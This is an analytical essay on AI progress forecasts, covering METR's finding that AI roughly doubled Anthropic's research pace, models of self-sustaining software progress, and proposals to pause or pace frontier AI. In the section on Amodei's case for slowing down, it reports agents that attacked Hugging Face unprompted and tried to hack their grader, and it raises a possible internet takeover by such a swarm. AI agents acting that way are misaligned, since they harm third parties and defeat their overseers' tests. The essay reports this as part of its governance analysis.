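A factor of 2.3 is a little over one doubling, so it would move the dates above by about four months at the latest pace. The larger question is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time-horizon estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

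These comparisons rely on horizons inferred from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which AI could achieve in 18 months at the latest benchmark pace, but which would take almost six years if each doubling took 14 months. A slowdown in computing would therefore matter much more for real work than for METR's tasks, where AI is already close to a one-month horizon.

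### Success by 2030 or a slowdown

In 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that because of the limits on computing, AI would either become transformative by around 2030 or start improving much more slowly. By "transformative" he mainly meant AI good enough to speed up AI research. Other writers drew similar conclusions that year.

Todd's argument starts with the inputs to AI progress. He expected companies to be able to afford training runs of about $10 billion by 2028, using clusters worth tens of billions. Another tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions, and the next would cost trillions. AI chips were on course to use 4% of American electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold increase would need 40%. He thought TSMC could comfortably make five times as many AI chips but would struggle to make 50 times as many. Researchers would also run short.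 OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, a rate no field can sustain for long.

Todd expected these limits to take effect between about 2028 and 2032. Algorithmic progress would slow at the same time, and the two slowdowns compound. If computing and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, effective compute grows 243-fold in two and a half years. If each grows by only 50% a year, the same gain takes almost seven years.

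Progress will slow unless, in time, AI either earns enough to pay for its own expansion or helps enough with research to replace the missing people and chips. Todd put the odds at roughly even, though he said his estimate moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

AI has since improved faster than he extrapolated. He projected a time horizon of about six hours for the end of 2026, but the best models have reached about a week. Investment has also continued. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who are among the more bullish, now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. If they are right, AI will be doing the research before the computing shortage begins.

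But there is also some support for the slower outcome Todd described, in which he expected AI to become superb at well-defined tasks and stay poor at messy ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests is ordinary work for an AI researcher, so this failure counts more against a forecast of automated research in 2027 than a failure at reading clocks would.

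If transformative AI does not arrive by 2030 and computing growth slows, it could still arrive later. Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute brings a 15% chance of reaching it. With one tenfold increase a year, the chance is 15% a year. If each increase takes three years, the chance falls to about 5% a year, but three increases still give a total chance of 39%, spread over nine years instead of three. A slowdown would remove the chance only if effective compute stopped growing, and under the industry's present plans it would still grow, but more slowly.

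## Whether AI-assisted research can keep progress going

Slower growth in computing would matter much less if AI could supply enough research labour to make up for it. Until November 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much labour AI was already supplying, because the evidence was inside AI companies.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of their report. METR's own list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes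 scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Mowshowitz, an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and newer unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

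Summaries of the assessment give different ranges, because METR's uncertainty has several parts:

| Range | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% confidence interval for the figure of 1.9 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Estimates under other reasonable ways of analysing the scores |
| 1.3 to 3 | Values that would not surprise METR, all things considered |

The last range is the most useful because it allows for mistakes that the statistics can't capture. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

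METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But this estimate covers only the current speed-up, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. *Over eight months of progress in two* also reports Anthropic's statement that human research produced the gains the company could identify in Mythos, an earlier model that made an unusually large jump.

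By METR's rounded figure, progress is twice as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI speeds it up by a factor of about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). Lifland and colleagues also read METR's estimates as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, and calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress.

METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next 12 months, but it also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

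Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

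There are some reasons to trust the finding anyway. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic's data also supports the finding. In August, the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one indicator in the private version of that report implied a factor of 1.97.

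So progress at Anthropic has probably sped up a good deal, though the exact factor is less certain, and the estimate of AI's share is weaker still. Most of the argument since November has been about that share and what would happen to it if computing stopped growing.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Researchers are only one of the inputs to AI progress, so if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made them much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

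Cotra starts from effective compute, which grows through both training compute and better software. Call the old growth rate of training compute c and that of software s, both in continuous terms, so that together they grow at s + c. If the total doubles while training compute grows no faster than before, software has to make up the whole difference:

new software growth = 2(s + c) − c = 2s + c

new software growth ÷ old software growth = 2 + c/s

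Software progress must now be three times as fast if chips and software used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if software contributed two-thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's contribution to it are uncertain. This calculation assumes that the benchmark index rises in line with effective compute.

The next step goes from software to labour. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally:

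pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

She also assumes that Anthropic's compute for experiments has not grown faster than before, so labour must have produced the whole speed-up. Because labour has an exponent of one half, it has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Software progress that is two to three times as fast therefore requires four to nine times as much labour.

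The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need more and more help to hold the new pace. Because Anthropic has held that pace for months, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, though she calls this very uncertain.

Ten times the labour here means a bigger gain than ten times the staff would bring, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to every researcher having ten days for each day that passes outside. Greenblatt had defined the idea earlier, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Under a fourfold speed-up of this kind, a company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them and have each employee work four times as fast. At the time, he thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that helpful.

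The answer depends most on the equal weighting. If labour's exponent were 0.8, the middle step would give only about 2.4 to 4 times as much labour. If the exponent were a third, it would give 8 to 27 times as much.

Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits well, but self-reports about AI are poor evidence. In a survey by METR (2026), people said that AI made their work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how the question was worded. They put the figure for March 2025 at 1.3. At about that time, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers took 20% longer with AI tools than without. These were different groups of people, but the contrast suggests that people can believe AI is speeding up their work even when it is slowing them down.

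METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attempt failed because too many developers refused to take part, as they did not want to work without AI. Some also ran several AI agents at once, so it was unclear how long a single task had taken. The refusals are a sign that the tools had become useful, but they also removed the best way to measure how useful the tools were.

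Code output is more objective evidence. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. All of the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This supports a large speed-up, but is far from enough to establish a tenfold one.

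### If Anthropic also used more chips for research

Cotra's tenfold figure depends on experiment compute having stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that it did. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas and can code them faster has good reason to give them more chips. Karthik Tadepalli uses a formula that he takes from Greenblatt:

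software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Here research compute means the chips that test ideas. Suppose that AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company raises research compute K-fold to match:

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Software progress is then K times as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. If 55% of that 80% came directly from AI's labour, that labour would account for 44% of the acceleration, and extra compute would account for another 36%.

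This also reduces the speed-up that researchers would need. Under the formula, making software progress 2.5 times as fast would take 5.3 times as much labour if only labour increased, but 2.5 times as much if compute increased in proportion.

Tadepalli's account is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can run many more experiments without growing its main training runs any faster. Anthropic's fast-growing compute bill isn't enough to establish whether the account is right, because the total doesn't show how much goes to experiments, and only growth above the earlier trend could explain an acceleration.

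The matching increase is the part most open to doubt. It is the right choice for a company that can buy as many chips as it likes at a constant price, but Anthropic's customers have run into usage limits and its suppliers have been short of memory. If extra chips were expensive or slow to arrive, Anthropic would have added fewer, and AI's labour would deserve more of the credit.

"Due to AI" is also ambiguous. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them more valuable, without AI it would have had neither the labour nor the chips. METR's 80% could be a fair answer to what would happen if the AI tools disappeared. For a plateau in computing, it is more relevant to ask what would happen if researchers kept the tools but didn't get the extra chips. By the formula, doubling researchers' productivity without adding compute would make software progress 2^0.55, or about 1.5, times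 as fast. AI would still help a lot, but less than the overall figure suggests. For the same reason, Tadepalli favours rules that limit research compute.

### When software progress sustains itself

AI-assisted research could double the pace of progress for a while, but the pace could then fall back if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether that happens depends on how much software improves for each increase in research effort.

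Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the case in which AI does all the research. Forethought, a research group, asks whether progress could then speed up on a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends on a ratio, r:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If r is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software. When software is twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of effort therefore leads to more than another doubling, and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before, and progress slows down.

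An example shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes six months, and doubling the effort doubles the speed of research at any given difficulty. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the previous one. The doublings take 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months and so on, adding up to less than 21 months however many there are. Physical limits or something else outside the model would take over long before then. If r is 0.5, the doublings take 6, 12 and 24 months and so on.

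Forethought estimated r from past research. For training language models, it started from the eight-month halving time that MIRI also cites. That figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run. The cost of running models of equal quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settled on a halving time of about six months for both training and running. Because the number of researchers has probably grown more slowly than that, Forethought concluded that r is likely above 1.

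Progress has varied a lot between fields. Training efficiency for image recognition doubled every 16 months, while close to half the families of computer algorithms Forethought looked at had barely improved in decades. Language models are the natural comparison for AI research, but a future method that behaved more like the algorithms that barely improved would have a much lower r.

The bigger problem is that Forethought measured research effort by the number of human researchers, even though the compute those researchers used was also growing. Suppose software efficiency grows fourfold a year, staff grow 1.6-fold and research compute grows fourfold. If only staff count as effort, r is about 3. If staff and compute count equally, effort grows about 2.5-fold a year and r is about 1.5.

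Even if each doubling of research effort brought 1.5 doublings in software efficiency, progress would not sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips, because only the labour half of the effort could grow. Doubling labour would raise total effort by half a doubling and software efficiency by about 0.75 of a doubling, so progress would slow down. For progress to sustain itself, software efficiency would have to grow more than 6.4-fold a year if labour and chips had equal weights, or about fivefold with Tadepalli's weights. Current estimates of algorithmic progress range from twofold to sixfold a year, so the evidence doesn't clearly show whether progress is fast enough to sustain itself.

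This calculation may be too pessimistic because it counts only the number of AI researchers and leaves out improvements in their ability. Davidson, whose note on METR's report breaks the feedback loop into stages, thinks these improvements matter. A moderate rise in benchmark scores recently produced a large rise in useful research labour, so that stage of the loop was much stronger than he had expected. He remains unsure about the next stage, in which the extra labour has to produce results without many more experiments.

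### Fixed chips and long training runs

Forethought considers two obstacles that might stop the process even if AI could do all the research. The first is that a fixed number of chips can run only a limited number of experiments at a time. A million AI researchers with only enough chips for a thousand would spend most of their time waiting or thinking carefully about which experiment to run next.

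Forethought answers that more efficient training methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can keep running more experiments on the same chips. This is true, but better methods helped human researchers in the same way, so the historical rate of progress already includes the benefit. Estimating r from history and then adding the benefit would count it twice.

Better experiments could help more. Human teams often run a test because the computing time costs less than having someone think about the question for a week. AI researchers with time to spare could plan each test more carefully and stop unpromising ones early, though nobody knows how much computing power this would save.

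The second obstacle is that training a new model can take months, and the model can't contribute to research until it is trained. Efficiency gains help here too. A developer that becomes four times as efficient can train an equally good model in a quarter of the time, keep the same schedule and use four times as much effective compute, or halve the time and double the effective compute. Developers can therefore shorten training runs by accepting a smaller improvement in each model, so training time slows the process but need not stop it.

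Some improvements also don't require a new main training run. Forethought cites an analysis of prompting, fine-tuning and the software around a model, in which single innovations often improved performance on particular kinds of task by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. A few matched about a hundredfold increase. Developers can't keep compounding these gains indefinitely, but they could improve one model considerably while waiting for the next.

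### Methods that only pay off at scale

Another difficulty is that some past gains credited to software may have come from increased computing power, because a new method can be almost useless in small models but valuable in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a model for each piece of text, might save 10% at a small scale but make training four times as efficient in runs 100,000 times larger.

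If researchers discover such a method early and companies then build much larger models, the gain appears in the records as better software. But with a fixed stock of chips, companies wouldn't build the larger models, and most of the gain wouldn't occur. Estimates of r based on a period when training runs were growing quickly would therefore be too high.

Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the error is small, because AI companies probably measure their software progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. In his example, a company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the company concludes that its software is 3.3 times as efficient.

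To predict what would happen with fixed chips, the company should instead train a model with its 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match this smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

On the logarithmic scale that determines r, going from 3.3 to 2.5 is a cut of about a quarter. That would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1 and so changes the conclusion. An r of 3 would fall to about 2.3, which changes nothing important. The numbers are invented, so they can't show how big the real error is, but Davidson's reassurance is worth less if r is close to the threshold.

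Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* casts more doubt on the whole set of estimates. Changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates of software progress nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, and that a few methods whose benefits grow with scale may explain much of the measured gain. If so, automated researchers would have to be good at producing data, and would find fewer improvements than past progress suggests.

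METR found no foreseeable bottleneck, which is some evidence against these worries, as Davidson notes. But the finding comes from a company whose compute was still growing.

### The sceptics' case

Ramez Naam also accepts that AI is helping to improve AI. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress very quickly by the standards of almost any other technology, but sees no sign of a sudden explosion to superintelligence.

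Naam argues in part that real AI research is harder than the benchmarks, and that impressive AI statistics translate into much smaller gains in actual progress. Anthropic's staff, for example, merged eight times as much code while its models improved about twice as fast, and only part of that speedup came from AI. Naam also thinks developers may need better AI just to maintain the present pace. The last step of Cotra's argument is similar, but Cotra takes it as a reason to think AI must already be helping enormously, while Naam expects less from future help because of it.

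Naam wrote in September that he saw no signs of acceleration, but METR has since found one at a leading company. This weakens one of his arguments but doesn't refute his main estimate, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed progress up for a time. Naam puts the loop at a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself, while Forethought thinks it is probably already strong enough. If both estimates were careful readings of the same evidence, they should not be so far apart. Much of the gap depends on whether benchmark gains and cheaper computation make an AI better at research, a question on which sceptics about general ability also tend to disagree with the AI companies.

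Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the related point in September 2026 that automating tasks is not the same as making faster progress. If AI does 90% of a researcher's work instantly and the other 10% takes as long as before, the researcher works at most ten times as fast. If AI does half of the work, the researcher works at most twice as fast. Reaching Cotra's tenfold figure in this way would require AI to take over nearly all of the work, but METR found that people were still essential to the most important parts of training.

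Researchers can loosen this limit by changing how they work. A team that can build experiments with very little work may try ten rough ideas instead of arguing about which one is best. But testing each one uses compute, which brings back the shortage that AI labour was supposed to relieve. Narayanan's point therefore seems strongest for a company short of chips, and weaker for Anthropic today.

Davidson falls between the two camps. He calls METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that society could cope with that. So even if the sceptics are right about self-sustaining growth, they could be wrong about a plateau in the next few years. At three times the old pace, ten years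 of progress would take a little over three years, and the diminishing returns that would eventually slow it down might come too late to matter.

### Measurements that could decide it

The simplest test is for METR to repeat its assessment in late 2027 and compare the pace of progress with the amount of AI labour behind it. If Anthropic's models were by then improving at three or four times the old rate, with no matching increase in research compute, the case for a self-sustaining loop would be much stronger. If AI had taken over far more of the work but progress was still at about twice the old rate, the extra labour would be going into keeping up with harder problems, which is roughly what Naam would predict.

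The test needs benchmarks on which models can still score higher. Models are nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that research-related abilities "are getting harder to measure". Harder tests should include research with no answer key, because a company could double its pace on checkable tasks without getting better at choosing good experiments.

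Figures on research compute would do much to settle the dispute between METR and Tadepalli. They would need to separate compute for experiments from compute for main training runs and work for customers, and to start before October 2025. If experiment compute has stayed on its earlier trend, Tadepalli's correction largely disappears. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates its compute and how much of its research is done by AI, and gives a first set of figures. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures from inside the company.

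Developers could also run Davidson's test at little cost by training a model with this year's methods and last year's compute. This would show how much of their software progress would continue if their number of chips stopped growing.

An experiment on research teams would be even more direct. Developers no longer want to work without AI, but a company could let everyone keep it and randomly give some teams larger compute budgets for experiments. If the teams with small budgets made almost as much progress, labour could replace a lot of compute. If they fell far behind, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon be waiting for results. The teams would have to work on similar problems for several months, and a company in a race may not want to hold back half of them for that long.

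Forecasts such as Lifland and colleagues' Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 offer a cruder test. Mowshowitz quotes another by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by the middle of that year and could be close to automating all of it by the end. If people at Anthropic are still choosing most of the important experiments in December 2027, both forecasts will have been wrong, probably because AI still lacks the kind of judgement that benchmarks have trouble measuring.

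## Whether a pause or slowdown could hold AI at a chosen level

If chips keep arriving and AI keeps speeding up research, progress will probably level off soon only if people decide to stop it. Some people building AI now treat its speed as something they can choose. In June 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Anthropic's view that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. The same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules. Three months later, Amodei called for a slowdown outright.

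Slowing AI progress is easier than holding AI at a chosen level. A slowdown delays when AI reaches each level, but to hold it at one, people have to stop progress and keep it stopped.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build new models, as METR's work at Anthropic later confirmed. The second was that during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

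He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models show both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them another year or two before AI reached critical levels and they spent that time on alignment (making AI act as its developers intend).

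His plan has three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and those countries would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law to support the plan, including the waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

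He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe that they couldn't, it would stop.

Of Amodei's three points, only the one about authoritarian states concerns whether a halt is feasible. The other two are reasons not to want one. An agreement that also bound those states would meet the feasibility objection, so his claim that a halt is infeasible depends on whether rivals could trust each other to keep such an agreement, which the essay hardly discusses.

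Anthropic has also acted alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports four measures:

- Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic says it will wait longer if it needs to.
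- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models.
- It has paused model launches.
- It has given outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.

One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent the six-week pause on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. The embedded evaluators are better placed to settle the question than anyone outside the company.

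Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may be substantial commercially, but the resulting delay to AI capabilities is probably much shorter.

### How much time each measure buys

The AI Futures Project has estimated how far several measures would push back its milestones. The figures for delays and waiting periods come from Lifland, and the figure for a cap on computing comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

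| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pre-training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | about 2 weeks |
| | Top-expert-dominating AI | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | about 2 months |
| | Top-expert-dominating AI | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | about a year |

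Delaying one training run achieves little because research continues. Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments, perhaps on the chips set aside for the run, and new chips keep arriving. A run delayed from November to January will therefore use better methods and perhaps more hardware. The finished model should be about as good as if Anthropic had always planned to start in January.

What Anthropic loses for good is six weeks of the new model's help with research. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model makes research 5% faster than the old one does. Going without it for 42 days then costs about two days of progress:

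42 × 0.05 = 2.1

If the new model made research 20% faster, the cost would be about eight days.

A waiting period works better because it delays the research help from every new model. It delays a Superhuman AI Researcher by roughly the length of the wait. It delays Top-expert-dominating AI by longer, probably because AI does most of the research by then, so each generation's wait also delays the next.

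These estimates are medians of wide ranges, and they rest on generous assumptions about the rules. The 14-day figure depends on the rule staying in force throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. However, Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days for the training delay is slightly too low.

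None of these measures would create a plateau. AI would still reach every level it would have reached without them, and a three-month waiting period would delay each one by less than half a year.

### Limits on computing for research

A cap on the share of computing used for capabilities research does more because it slows the research directly. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. Under a strict limit, the share for research might fall to about 19% and the share for customers rise to 51%.

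Under a 15% cap, the company in this example would have only 23% as much computing for research as before. In the formula that Tadepalli uses, research compute has an exponent of 0.45, so if the amount of research labour stayed the same, software would improve about half as fast:

0.23^0.45 ≈ 0.52

The real slowdown would be larger, because the cap also covers the chips that run AI agents doing research.

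But a cap set as a percentage rises with the company's total compute. If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, as the world's additions of AI chips do, 15% of it will equal 64% of the original total after about 19 months. If it grows fourfold a year, that takes just over a year. The company then has as much research compute as it had before the cap, and the amount keeps growing. To hold AI at a fixed level, regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage.

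The cap is therefore a good way to gain time quickly but a poor way to stop progress. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps and waiting periods about equally, with caps perhaps slightly better. Its ideal is to combine the immediate slowdown from a cap with the longer-term benefits of a waiting period.

The AI Futures Project has also proposed stricter rules. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the American government could start with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, enforced by making companies devote all their computing power to serving customers. It could then require them to devote perhaps 70% to customers and 25% to published safety research, or bar them from using models less than nine months old for AI research. The most ambitious option is a ceiling on risk, such as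 a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, but outside assessors would have to estimate that risk, and nobody yet knows how to do so reliably.

All of these rules depend on knowing how companies use their chips. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that even a waiting period requires audited reports on computing, since a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that nobody was watching. The proposed system logs every job, the chips it used and its purpose, and a third party checks the company's totals. On the proposal's own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic version could not withstand a company determined to cheat, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company reporting 15% for research could actually be using 21%.

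### Slowing down alone

A country that slows down by itself may lose its lead. This is the main disagreement between Amodei and Lifland, who both want slower progress. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says little about agreements with other countries. Lifland thinks getting the risk that low requires many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore thinks the United States should pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and try hard for an agreement. In his view, if talks fail, it should resume as slowly as it can without losing.

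In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely, criticizes Amodei for asserting without argument that careful work can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

How long the leading country could pause before its rival caught up depends partly on how the rival has been making progress. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower improves through its own research and by copying what the leader has already discovered. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it slows down and takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

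That gives the leader some room to slow down, perhaps more than Gan's example suggests. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is its AI computing power, about nine times China's, which a few months of slower research would not remove. This advantage should matter more as AI does more of the research, because chips can then substitute for researchers.

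The choice of rule matters when the follower keeps racing. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed. A monthly risk ceiling in the leading country raises it to 97%, and a rule that makes researchers use older models, much like a waiting period, raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and give a less careful follower time to catch up. Limiting capabilities research to 5% of computing, with 25% for safety, spreads the delay out more and lowers the probability to 41%.

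The percentages are calculated from invented risk figures, so they are weak evidence of the real danger. The warning about timing is more useful. A waiting period that would help if every country adopted it could make things worse if only one did, although Gan's version of the rule differs from the one Amodei proposes.

Better security also lets a leader pause for longer before a follower catches up. Halving the rate at which discoveries spread to the follower would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15. Anthropic delayed its training run partly to protect its weights, so the delay may be worth more than the two or three days Lifland estimates.

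### Two plans for an international stop

The most detailed plan for stopping at a chosen level is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents as a story about the next 14 years. Its authors recommend this course but do not predict it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they don't think people can prevent superintelligence for good, but want to delay it until the world is ready. In their story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the delay.

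*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how the United States and China could reach an agreement in 2029 and enforce it without trusting each other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that inspectors from both countries could audit. Few companies can make such chips, and big data centres are hard to hide. The plan estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that equipment to monitor the chips' use would take a year or two to prepare.

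The two countries would then raise a shared limit on capabilities step by step. In 2035 they would pause at about the level of the top human experts and use vast numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment and other problems. Development would restart in 2040. If the work took longer, Alexander thinks they should wait, even until 2100.

He also gives three reasons why they might not be able to. Agreements break down, as when Russia suspended New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023. A country might use the hidden 1.5% of its chips to develop dangerous AI, though by the plan's estimate this would take more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also improve, so a dangerous AI might eventually need only the hardware of a university laboratory, and inspectors could not find every machine of that size.

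MIRI wants to stop much sooner. In November 2025 it published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, a limit that GPT-4 exceeded about twentyfold in 2023. It would also require countries to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to monitored sites, and prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing models.

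The AI Futures Project calls MIRI's proposal Plan S. An *AI 2040* co-author writes, in the discussion of the project's announcement, that it might even be better than Plan A. Plan S would leave less risk from existing AI, but researchers would have much weaker AI to help them with alignment. Plan A would give them help from AI at the level of top experts, but only if that AI is safe enough to use. It would also let AI get closer to a dangerous level before the countries stop, which leaves less margin if they stop late.

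### Less time to respond as the pause goes on

Gan mainly asks how long rivals would keep an agreement like Plan A. Under the pause, both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and their stocks of chips keep growing. A country that breaks the agreement later therefore starts with more computing power and needs less time to reach the level where the other stopped.

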